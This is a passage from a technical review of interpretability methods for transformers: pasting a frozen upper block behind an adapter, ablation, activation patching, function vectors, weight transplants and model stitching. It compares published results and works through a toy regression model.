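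The leftover at a token is the real activation minus the mapped one. If the upper block does poorly, these leftovers can help explain why. Adding back each token's own leftover restores the intact network exactly. Adding a leftover from the same position in an unrelated prompt restores much of the normal variation, but not the information about the current prompt. If that improves the score, the block probably needed activations with a normal spread. If only the token's own leftover helps, the block relies on something besides Φ(x), the label and the position. If small errors seem to grow through the block, a reasonable next step would be to match the later layers' activations as well, as Athanasiadis and colleagues do.

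A second test would send vectors of length 1 pointing in every direction through the same frozen maps. These are the inputs of ordinary linear regression, but now no adapter can adjust to them. The two scores together would help explain the published result:

| Score with true values of Φ(x) | Score with vectors in every direction | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near optimal | Near optimal | The block performs regression on its normal inputs, and the ability extends to others |
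| Near optimal | Poor | The block performs regression on its normal inputs, but the published score depended on the adapter's training |
| Poor | Near optimal or poor | The block needs something the maps leave out, or small errors grow inside it |

Liu and Chen's test could also be adapted to the published adapters. The experimenter would record the range of each neuron's activity in layers 5 to 12 on the original prompts, then repeat the pasting with every neuron held within its range. A sharp rise in risk would show that the good score had depended on activity outside those ranges. If the risk stayed the same, the good score could still depend on an unusual combination of normal values. A detector at the cut would be less useful, because it would probably flag any adapter that faithfully passed on inputs pointing in every direction.

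## What do ablation and patching show that pasting does not, and the reverse?

Pasting tests what the upper block can do with a new task and a trained adapter, but it can't show how much the block contributes in the intact network. Ablation and activation patching are better suited to measuring that, because they keep the network and its task and change only selected activations. However, they provide little evidence about whether a component could work without the layers before it.

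### How the other methods work

Ablation removes the output of a component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and measures how much worse the network does. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, which removes only the part that varies between prompts. For example, if a head outputs about 5 on every prompt, later layers will have adjusted to that value during training, so zeroing it can do damage even if the head carries no information about the prompt.

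Activation patching uses two prompts. In a common test, the clean prompt might be "After Mary and John sat down, John handed the menu to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary hands over the menu, so the answer becomes "John". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers run the model on both prompts, save the clean activations, then repeat the corrupted run with some of its activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer changes to "Mary", the substituted activations were enough to restore it.

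The experimenter can also patch in the reverse direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. A large drop in performance then means the clean answer depends on the replaced activation, as *HydraHead* (2026) explains. The two directions can give different results. If two heads each supply the answer, corrupting one may change nothing, while restoring either one may be enough to recover the answer.

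A more demanding test is to move an activation into a prompt for a different task. If a head's activation represents the instruction to add, moving it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Parameter transplant instead copies a component's weights into another network, the host. The copied component then computes its output from the host's activations.

| Method | What it removes | What it inserts | What it trains | What it tests |
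|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A component's output | Zeros | Nothing | Whether the network needs the output |
| Mean ablation | The part of the output that varies between prompts | The average output | Nothing | Whether the network needs that varying part |
| Patching, clean into corrupted | A corrupted activation | The clean activation | Nothing | Whether the activation can restore the answer |
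| Patching, corrupted into clean | A clean activation | The corrupted activation | Nothing | Whether the answer depends on the activation |
| Moving an activation to another prompt | The second prompt's activation | An activation from a prompt with a different task | Nothing | Whether the activation carries the task with it |
| Parameter transplant | A component's weights in the host | Its weights from another network | Nothing | Whether the learned weights work in the host |
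| Pasting | The lower block and the original task | An adapter and a new task | The adapter | Whether the upper block can do the new task without the lower block |

Among these methods, only pasting trains anything, although model stitching also trains a map.

### A toy model with two blocks

A small example shows where the methods disagree. Each prompt contains one example and one query, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1. The example's label is w·x₁, without noise, and w has mean 0 and variance 1 across prompts. The network keeps an estimate v of w, starting at 0, and predicts v·x₂. Because x₁² = 1, a gradient step changes v to

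v + η(w − v),

which removes a share η of the remaining error. Several steps in a row also remove a fixed share, only a larger one. Let the lower block remove a share f of the error and the upper block a share g. The estimate is then fw at the cut, and the upper block adds the update

g(w − fw).

The example passes through the lower block unchanged, so the upper block can use it too. The three cases are:

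- **The upper block does all the learning:** f = 0 and g = 1.
- **The upper block can learn, but the lower block has already done so:** f = 1 and g = 1.
- **The blocks share the steps:** f = g = 3/4, which is two steps of size 0.5 in each block.

For patching, the clean and corrupted prompts have the same inputs, but the clean prompt has weight a and the corrupted prompt has weight b. Recovery is how far the final estimate moves from its corrupted value toward its clean value, as a percentage of the gap between them. In the pasting test, the adapter supplies the example and an estimate of 0. Guessing zero has a risk of 1.

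| Test | Upper block does all | Lower block already has | Shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the intact network | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Risk without the upper block's update | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Risk with the lower block's estimate set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Risk without either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery from patching the upper block's update | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Recovery from patching the lower block's estimate | 0% | 0% | 20% |
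| Risk when pasted | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Zero and mean ablation give the same results here, because both the estimate and the update average to zero over prompts.

Pasting gives a perfect score whether the upper block normally does all the learning or none of it. Removing the upper block's update distinguishes these cases, since the risk rises to 1 if the block does all the learning and stays at 0 if it does none. But ablation alone would be misleading when the lower block has already learned w. Removing either block's contribution then doesn't raise the risk, so an experimenter who removed only one at a time might conclude that neither block learns. Removing both raises the risk to 1. The pasting score also shows that the upper block could have learned w on its own.

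Patching can also miss what the lower block has learned. When the lower block has already learned w, its estimate is perfect, yet moving that estimate into the corrupted run recovers nothing. The upper block still receives the corrupted label, so it corrects the estimate from a back to b. Holding the upper block's update at its corrupted value raises recovery from 0 to 100 percent in this case, and from 20 to 80 percent in the shared case. Path patching applies this idea to real networks by changing only what one component sends to another along a chosen route. Patching the entire activation at the cut restores the clean answer in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

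Pasting can also hide the fact that the lower and upper blocks share the work. When they share the steps, the upper block alone reaches only 3/4 of the correct estimate, but an adapter that multiplies the labels by 4/3 compensates exactly and reduces the risk from 0.0625 to 0. In 20 dimensions, gradient steps leave different fractions of the error in different directions, so rescaling the labels would hide less of the shortfall.

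The probe results suggest that the original network's lower block hadn't finished the regression, but it may have started it. Guo and colleagues published no ablation or patching of the intact network that would settle which case it resembles. One useful ablation would stop each x token from attending to earlier tokens in layers 5 to 12. If the risk stayed low, the lower block would already have moved the necessary information to the x token. A rise would be less conclusive, since the lower block might have stored an estimate of w at an earlier token for the upper block to read.

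### Can an activation carry a computation to another prompt?

Some activations do carry a task from one prompt to another. The best-known examples are function vectors. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how to build one. The experimenter records the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token, averages them over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, and combines the averages into one vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

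Function vectors can work across different ways of writing a prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared transfer within a style, such as from one natural-language prompt to another, with transfer between styles. In the base version of Gemma-2, mean accuracy was 61 percent within styles and 64 percent between them, and none of the six models showed a significant difference. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the vectors tended to work only when taken from key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and reported no success with them in Gemma 3.

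A transfer may also fail because the experimenter moved too little of the network's state. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that replacing the activation at one position never transferred the task, although a probe could identify the task there with 100 percent accuracy. Replacing activations at several positions, about 30 percent of the way through the network, transferred it 96 percent of the time.

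Whether changing activations has the intended effect also depends on the kind of information. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied small Gemma models that by default put formatting marks around JSON, a structured data format. Replacing late-layer activations with ones from a run without the marks removed the marks in all 10 trials. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe also perfectly separated made-up entities from real ones, but pushing activations along the average difference between the two groups made the model fabricate more answers.

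In-context regression is a poor fit for function vectors. Averaging over prompts with different weights w removes w, because the weights average to zero. The vector might still cause a network to perform regression, but it could not contain the rule the network has to learn from each prompt.

#### Quirke's test of attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether success on the usual tests predicts successful transfer. The study covered three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It took the heads through four tests:

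1. Zero the head's output and measure the damage to the correct answer.
2. Check whether a linear probe can read the type of task from the head's activation.
3. Zero the head again, then restore its clean activation at some positions in the same prompt.
4. Move the activation to a matched prompt that asks for a different computation.

In Qwen, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on clock-time prompts by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82 percent of the effect of zeroing it, compared with only 6 percent at the answer's tokens. The head therefore seemed to matter while the model was processing the question.

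Quirke then moved this head's activation from a prompt that adds times to one that subtracts them. The activation carried over general information about the source prompt rather than the operation. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation and there was no new operation to transfer. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers from the source prompt and of irrelevant format options rose too.

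Other heads with nearly complete repair had almost no effect when moved, or the wrong one:

| Model and prompts | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in the source answer after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digit properties | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 95% | −0.210 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and no head passed it. Success on the probe test was weak evidence because randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the prompt types at least as well as the selected heads.

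#### How strong is the negative result?

A method that never detects transfer would also give these results, so Quirke ran positive controls. In Qwen, adding a known function vector to a comparison prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent. But when the prompt specified the opposite comparison, adding the same vector never succeeded. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but this control does not show that it can override an existing one, which the head tests required.

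A second control did involve overriding an instruction. Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of each result. One of them developed a compact internal signal for the operation. Pushing that signal toward the other operation made the network give that operation's answer 94 percent of the time, up from 4 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random push of the same size. The other two networks did not develop a strong signal, so they provided no test of the method. The successful push also changed the combined activation rather than a single head's output.

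Quirke therefore does not claim that the large models lack a transferable signal for the operation. The signal could be in the MLPs, in a combination of heads, or in heads that Quirke did not test. The prompts also varied little, with fixed templates and 25 items of each kind.

Failure to transfer a head's activation to another prompt would not be evidence against a good pasting score either. Patching moves the result of processing one prompt, while pasting keeps the weights that do the processing. In the toy model, the upper block can contain a complete learning procedure even though patching the lower block's perfect estimate into another prompt recovers nothing.

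### Moving weights instead of activations

Parameter transplant is closer to pasting because it also moves trained weights to a new setting. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) compared it with inserting activations. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For a period early in training, the models usually prefer the repeated name, John. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model prefers the correct name only 32 percent of the time.

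Later in training, one attention head learns to lower the score of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin found this head in each mature model by replacing each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and choosing the head whose replacement hurt performance the most. In the mature 160M model, 93 percent of this head's attention from the last token goes to the second mention of the repeated name, compared with less than 1 percent at the worst checkpoint.

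Two interventions brought the mature head into the early model. An activation graft ran the mature model on the same prompt and inserted the head's output into the early model. A parameter transplant copied the head's query, key, value and output weights, which determine where it attends and what it passes on. After the transplant, the early model ran normally, and the transplanted head computed its output from the early model's activations.

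The table gives the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score. A positive value means the model scores the correct name higher on average.

| Pythia model | Early | Early with the mature head's weights | Mature | Share of the improvement recovered | Share recovered with eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
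| 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The random heads came from outside a group that strongly promotes the correct name. Eight of them recovered far less than the one selected head, so copying mature weights does not help in general. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model raised the score only from −0.75 to −0.54, so training must have changed what the head computes, not only the strength of its output.

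The activation graft improved the score by 0.58 in the 160M model and 0.75 in the 410M model. A control head with an output of similar size changed it by 0.01 and −0.35. The transplants improved the same scores by 1.60 and 2.58. They may have helped more because a transplanted head can respond to the early model's own activations, but the two interventions may also differ in how many token positions they affect.

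The recovery was incomplete because other heads also contribute. In the 410M model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share from 67.9 to 88.1 percent. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the selected head's output in the mature 160M model with its average, the score fell from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still preferred the correct name on 78 percent of prompts.

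#### How a transplant differs from pasting

Transplanting a head involves no trained adapter, so the result can't be due to an adapter that learned the task or found unusual activations that happen to work. The head has to use whatever the host provides. But the host's earlier layers remain and may perform part of the task, so the result does not show that the head can work without them.

A transplant also needs the host to use a compatible format. Sharing a training run probably helps two checkpoints meet this requirement. Networks trained separately may represent the same information along different directions, so a transplant could fail even if the component itself works. An adapter can correct this mismatch.

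For the regression network, one could copy layers 5 to 12 and the output map from the final checkpoint into an earlier one from the same run. Ideally, the earlier checkpoint's lower block would already compute Φ(x) but not yet perform any regression. Near-optimal predictions on the original task would then be good evidence that the upper block can do the regression from its normal kind of input, without an adapter. Such a checkpoint might not exist, because the two blocks may develop together.

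Transplants can also correct a mistake that activation patching can lead to. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can seem important because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier ones. If an upper block only copied the lower block's estimate to the output, patching the upper block's output would completely restore the clean answer, even though the lower block had done all the learning. Sun and colleagues copied the weights of single heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into the same model before tuning, kept the prompt fixed, and measured how much of an internal signal for following instructions returned. Components in early layers appeared to be the source of the learned change, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered the signal and routed it onward.

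### What can go wrong with ablation and patching?

#### How much does an ablation remove?

Zeroing a component's output does not always remove the information it carries. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the output to 0 makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than it normally would for a false statement, even when the statement is true.

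Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such changes on one scale. If v is the inserted value, m the midpoint between a statement's normal value and the value for its opposite, and Δ the opposite value minus the normal one, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the opposite value. In the example, zeroing gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. If the prompts are balanced, mean ablation gives an average dose near 0, but the dose varies between prompts and can be large when the neuron's values for true and false are close together.

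#### Other components compensate

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance if others make up for its loss, as in the toy model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components first and then measuring which others have become more important. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, adding the backups to an incomplete set of components lowered its measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

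Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until an ablation activates them, whereas Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing new switches on. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. As they varied the dose applied to these neurons, the contributions of 68 of 81 later directions in the models' weights changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 moved against the lost signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well.

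The toy model suggests that both descriptions can fit the same network. The upper block's update is g(w − v), where v is the estimate it receives. If the lower block has already found w, the update is zero and the upper block looks dormant. As an ablation shrinks v, the update grows linearly, but the formula stays the same. This linear relationship may not hold everywhere. Ahmad and colleagues tested it mainly on true-or-false answers. In one further test, on the name task in GPT-2 Small, 7 of the 10 heads that the intervention could reach followed it.

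#### Did the patch transfer information or only destroy it?

A patch always overwrites something, and the overwriting alone can cause the effect. In the early 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the second mention of the repeated name with one from a sentence that had a different name there. This improved the score by 0.95, and a random vector of the same length improved it by 0.92. In the mature model, both replacements lowered the score by about 4.12. The information in the new activation therefore made almost no difference, and the effect came from losing the old one.

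Good controls can reveal this. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with one from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and with patches to as many randomly chosen heads elsewhere in the network. The random-block control in a pasting experiment has a similar purpose.

#### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

Patching can produce an unnatural activation even when the patch is built from natural ones. Grant and colleagues show this in a small two-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes. Adding the average difference between the classes to an activation switches on a unit that is inactive on every natural input, and that unit changes the network's decision. When they move the patched activation back into the range of natural ones, the effect disappears.

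Ordinary patching involves no training, so it probably carries less of this risk than pasting. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no case where patching in a complete natural activation succeeded by relying on neurons outside their normal ranges.

Liu and Chen also tested a remedy for trained interventions that might help with adapters. In a GPT-2 model with planted pathways, they added a penalty for pushing later activations away from their natural patterns. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended mainly on the more visible planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty failed when they barred the intervention from using the natural signal, and nearly all the remaining successes still depended on planted pathways. For the regression adapter, such a penalty would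 have the same weakness as a detector at the cut, because it might penalize inputs merely for pointing in every direction.

Experimenters can also use ablation inside a pasted network. In *Borrowed Geometry*, replacing one head's activation in a pasted Gemma block cut accuracy from 94 to 56 percent. For the regression network, the experimenter could ablate each of the 64 heads in layers 5 to 12 twice, once in the intact network on its original task and once in the pasted network on linear regression. If the same heads mattered in both, the pasted block would probably be working much as it does in the intact network. The good pasting score would be weaker evidence about how the intact network learns if different heads mattered.

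## What happens when the block is cut from a language model?

Frozen layers from language models can help copy bit strings, classify images and control a simulated robot, and in most of these tests they do better than untrained layers. Layers from one language model can also work inside another. But no published experiment appears to have discarded a language model's lower block and shown that the upper block still learns a new rule from each prompt, as Guo and colleagues did with their small network.

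### Frozen language models on other kinds of data

Researchers ran frozen language models on new kinds of input before anyone cut one in two. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward weights and gave it bit strings, image patches and protein sequences. They trained a linear input layer, a linear output layer, the vectors that mark each token's position, and the scales and offsets in the normalization steps. None of these trained parts can move information between tokens, and in one image task they made up 0.086 percent of the network.

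The task closest to in-context learning was a memory test. The network received five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and had to restore the whole string. The frozen GPT-2 scored 100 percent, and an otherwise untrained transformer with the same parts trained scored 75.8 percent. Copying the visible bits and guessing the hidden ones would give about 75 percent, so the untrained layers recalled almost nothing.

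Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen model did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. But they had used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for nearly all tasks. Their claim did not hold up when Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and three runs per setting. The table gives their accuracies at the best rate for each.

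| Task | Frozen, untrained | Frozen, trained on text | Fully trained from scratch | Fully trained, starting from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list operations | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Small photographs | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| The same photographs, one gray pixel per token | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

Full training did best on every task, usually by a wide margin. Tuning changed the size of the advantage that text-trained layers had over untrained ones, but did not remove it. On handwritten digits, the advantage fell from 6.3 points in the original results to 0.5. On the photographs with one pixel per token, it rose from 2.5 points to 10.5. A random-block control can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of training if the experimenter does not tune the learning rate separately for each block.

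Rothermel and colleagues also found that the code for the original list task cut sequences of up to 2,000 tokens down to 512, dropping the closing brackets and making the long problems impossible to solve. *Borrowed Geometry* credits the correction of the 2021 claim to a paper by Naik and Gupta that seems impossible to find under the title given. The description fits Rothermel and colleagues' work.

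### Learning a new rule with a frozen GPT-2

Most of those tasks have a fixed rule, which the trained input and output layers can help to store. In the frozen GPT-2 experiment in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, the rule changed with every prompt, so those layers could not store it. In one task, the rule was a conjunction, such as "the label is 1 when bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0". The trained input network handled one token at a time, so only the frozen layers could compare examples.

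The frozen GPT-2 learned conjunctions somewhat better than nearest-neighbor prediction, which gives a new input the label of the most similar earlier input. It did much better than an untrained transformer of the same size, but fell far short of the near-perfect accuracy of transformers trained in full on the task.

The experimenters then tested whether GPT-2 could do nearest-neighbor prediction itself. Each prompt had 20 inputs with random labels, followed by 80 whose labels came from the nearest-neighbor rule. The frozen GPT-2 predicted those 80 labels almost perfectly, while the untrained transformer barely beat chance. Some attention heads in GPT-2 attended from a new input to the label of its nearest earlier neighbor. These heads resemble induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence, but they also work when the match is only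 approximate.

This is the best evidence that training on text gives a transformer mechanisms for learning from examples that also work on other inputs. But the experimenters kept every layer, so they did not test an upper block on its own.

### A slice from the middle of Gemma

*Borrowed Geometry*, by the independent researcher Abay Bektursun, comes closer to pasting because it discards the earlier layers. The main experiments use layers 24 to 29 of Gemma 4 31B, which has 60 layers numbered from 0. These layers come from the middle of the model rather than the top, and Bektursun removed the layers on both sides of them.

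The slice has no output map because the later layers were removed, so Bektursun trained a new one along with the input layer. This makes the test less strict than the 2023 one, in which Guo and colleagues' upper block had to produce the prediction in a form its original output map could use. A new output map can pick out any useful direction among the 5,376 numbers in a Gemma activation.

The slice was given four tasks with bit strings. The first two are copying a string and adding binary numbers. In the third, called Rule 90, each new bit is 1 if the old bit's two neighbors differ and 0 if they match. In the fourth, associative recall, the network receives a list of items, then one of them again, and must produce the item that followed it in the list. The table gives the share of wrong bits, which is 0.5 for guessing.

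| Task and length | Gemma layers | Untrained layers, two runs | Small transformer trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, 30 | 0.181 | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.068 |
| Addition, 30 | 0.209 | 0.380 and 0.379 | Not reported |
| Rule 90, 30 | 0.252 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.164 |
| Rule 90, 20 | 0.0002 | 0.459 and 0.486 | 0.022 |
| Associative recall, 30 | 0.0505 | Not reported | 0.4395 |

The untrained layers have the same width and number of heads as Gemma's, but they use standard attention, which divides scores by the square root of the head's dimension. Gemma's layers omit this division, so with random weights each token attends almost entirely to one other token. An untrained copy of Gemma would fail partly for that reason, so Bektursun built the control with standard scaling.

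The strongest result in the table is on Rule 90 at length 20, the longest length used in training. The Gemma layers made almost no errors there and beat both the untrained layers and the small transformer. At length 30 the small transformer did better than the Gemma layers, as it also did on copying. The Gemma layers seem to have helped the interface learn the rule at the lengths used in training, but they did not help it extend the rule to longer ones.

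#### How much did the interface do?

Bektursun describes the trained interface as linear, with 113,000 parameters, but the paper is inconsistent. An appendix gives that figure for a smaller slice, layers 25 to 27, and about 500,000 for the linear interface around all six layers. The runs reported alongside the untrained layers trained 6.1 million parameters, including an external memory.

An interface with a memory can combine tokens itself, so it needs the same check as Guo and colleagues' transformer-layer adapter. On Rule 90, Bektursun ran the large interface with only a normalization step in place of the Gemma layers. Its error was 0.496 at length 20, so the interface could not do the task alone.

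The smaller interfaces give clearer evidence. With six Gemma layers and the linear interface, the error was 0.193 for copying and 0.048 for associative recall. With three layers and 113,000 parameters, the errors were 0.225 and 0.057. A linear interface without a memory cannot connect one token with another, so the Gemma layers must have found the right item in the list.

#### What associative recall does and doesn't show

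Of the four tasks, only associative recall has content to learn that changes from prompt to prompt. It is also the only one without a published result for untrained layers. That gap matters because an untrained slice might do well here too. Zhong and Andreas found that untrained transformers can solve a similar task with markers and values if they are wide enough. Their successful networks had a width of 1,024, about a fifth of Gemma's.

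The comparison with the small transformer can't fill this gap. That network had two layers and 6.36 million parameters, and Bektursun tried only two learning rates. It learned to recall from lists of length 4, with an error of 0.052, but performed near chance on lists of length 8 or more.

A further experiment suggests that a small transformer can solve associative recall well, but that ordinary training did not find the solution. Bektursun trained a four-layer transformer with 5.27 million parameters on the task and got an error of 0.408 at length 30. When training also rewarded the network for matching the activations of the Gemma layers, the error fell to 0.051 in the one run reported. The frozen Gemma layers may therefore help mainly by providing a better starting point.

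#### Where the Gemma layers failed

On a task with nested brackets, the frozen layers had an error between 0.024 and 0.036 at length 30 with every readout tried, while the small transformer trained from scratch had an error of 0.0011. The frozen layers also did poorly on the Game of Life, a two-dimensional relative of Rule 90.

The results on continuous numbers are the most relevant to regression. In predicting a standard chaotic time series, the Gemma layers had an error of 0.122, compared with 0.051 for a random recurrent network with a trained output layer and 0.003 for a fully trained recurrent network. These results give little reason to expect a Gemma block to match the precision of Guo and colleagues' upper block, which came from a network trained only on regression. However, the task does not test in-context regression, because each series follows a fixed rule.

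### The robot task

Bektursun also used single Gemma layers to operate a simulated robot arm that manipulates cubes. The trained parts learned from recorded behavior, not by trial and error. With layer 26, the arm succeeded in 60 percent of attempts on average, compared with about 1 percent for an untrained layer of the same shape. A second control, an untrained layer with standard attention scaling, scored 0 in one run.

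The three runs with layer 26 averaged 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 46 points. Two peaked at 96 and 88 percent, and the third peaked at 24 percent and then fell to 0. Layer 24 averaged 42 percent, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. A published method without Gemma scores 74 percent. All three runs with the untrained layer failed, so the trained weights probably helped, but three runs are too few to say how much.

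On a second robot task, layer 24 reached 97 percent and an untrained Gemma layer reached 87 percent, so most of that performance required no training on text. Neither task tests in-context learning, because the goal stays the same throughout training and the trained input and output layers can store much of the solution.

#### Which heads matter?

To find out what the layers contributed, Bektursun compared two measurements for each of the 192 attention heads in the six-layer slice. The first was how strongly the head attended to matching words in 95 English sentences. The second was how much zeroing the head raised the error on a bit-string task.

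Across the four tasks, five heads ranked first or second in importance. Four of them were among the 38 heads with the highest English scores, and the fifth ranked 114th. Bektursun calculates that the probability of at least four of the five being in the top 38 by chance is 0.006. This suggests that heads that match words in English also tend to match bits in these tasks.

One of the four, head 28 in layer 26, also mattered for the robot. In one trained controller, zeroing it cut the number of successes from 19 out of 30 to 3, while zeroing a head with a low English score cut it to 14. This comparison exaggerates how unusual head 28 was, because zeroing a head in this layer lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points on average, and zeroing the comparison head lowered it by only 17. Zeroing any of three other heads did more damage than zeroing head 28. When Bektursun retrained the controller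 five times, zeroing head 28 did on average 1.8 times as much damage as zeroing the comparison head.

The English score also failed to predict which heads in layer 26 mattered for the robot. Heads with higher scores tended to matter less (rank correlation −0.37). Any match between English and other tasks therefore holds for the slice as a whole and is of little use for predicting which individual heads matter.

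Two other tests on the bit-string tasks gave negative results. Moving the activation of one of the four heads from one prompt to another did not transfer the answer, since the output matched the source prompt's bits 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is chance. When Bektursun kept only the four heads and zeroed the other 188, the error rose to chance on every task. Zeroing only the four raised the error on associative recall from 0.05 to 0.07, so the other heads could do nearly all of that task without them. On the other three tasks, zeroing the four raised the error from between 0.22 and 0.27 to between 0.43 and 0.47.

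### Exchanging layers between language models

One can also test whether layers are reusable by moving them into another language model, where the task is still language and the layers receive input from a working lower block.

Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, stitched pairs of language models together with a linear map trained on next-token prediction. The pairs included models of different sizes from the Pythia and OPT families, and Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which divide text into tokens differently. Joins in the middle of the networks worked best. The combined models had a somewhat higher loss than the originals and generated fluent text, though one output said that functional MRI, which is normally used to image the brain, produces images of the heart.

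The first 16 layers of a Pythia model could even be joined to a larger one from its third layer onward. Baek and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle of a network still contain information about the original tokens, so the map can turn them back into something like early-layer activations. If so, the second model may just be processing the original tokens again, and a successful join would not be evidence that it used anything the first model had computed.

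In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used direct matching instead. They fitted maps in both directions, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

| Lower block | Upper block | Stitched model | Intact model that supplied the lower block | Intact model that supplied the upper block |
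|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.99 | 3.60 | 3.14 |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 3.07 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 3.28 | 2.52 | 2.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.73 | 2.36 | 2.52 |

Five of the six stitched models did worse than both of the models they came from. The sixth, GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, only equaled the smaller model. In the worst Gemma case, the loss was 0.92 higher than the intact 9B model's, so the stitched model gave the correct token about 40% as much probability on a typical prediction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models share many features but use their activations differently enough that a linear map can't recover the better model's performance. Small matching errors that grow in later layers, as Mai and colleagues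 found in vision models, might explain part of the drop in performance.

#### Replacing layers that read the prompt

One exchange does involve learning from a prompt. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) used a five-step artificial translation task. Each step shifts a string of letters by one place, then replaces the letters in pairs using a list of rules called a phrasebook. They first trained Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model, on 300,000 random sets of phrasebooks, with one example per set. The model learned to translate with whatever phrasebooks the prompt contained, without writing out the intermediate steps.

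They then trained a copy of this model on one fixed set of phrasebooks while gradually removing the rules from the prompt, until the copy had the rules in its weights. To find out which layers held the rules, they put groups of neighboring layers from the copy into the original model and left one phrasebook out of the prompt. If the combined model still translated correctly, the moved layers had to contain the missing rules.

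A small group of layers was enough to store each phrasebook, and the groups barely overlapped. The groups also followed the order of the steps. In the original model, changing a later phrasebook in the prompt first affected activations in later layers. The layers that stored a phrasebook in the copy ended about where the original model started to read that phrasebook from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues show these results as a heat map, without accuracies.

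The experiment needed no joining map, presumably because the copy was derived from the original and kept its format. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that particular layers perform particular steps. But the lower layers stayed in place and carried out the earlier steps, so no group of layers had to work without them. The moved layers also replaced rules from the prompt with stored rules, which is nearly the opposite of isolating a learner.

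#### When a transplant fails

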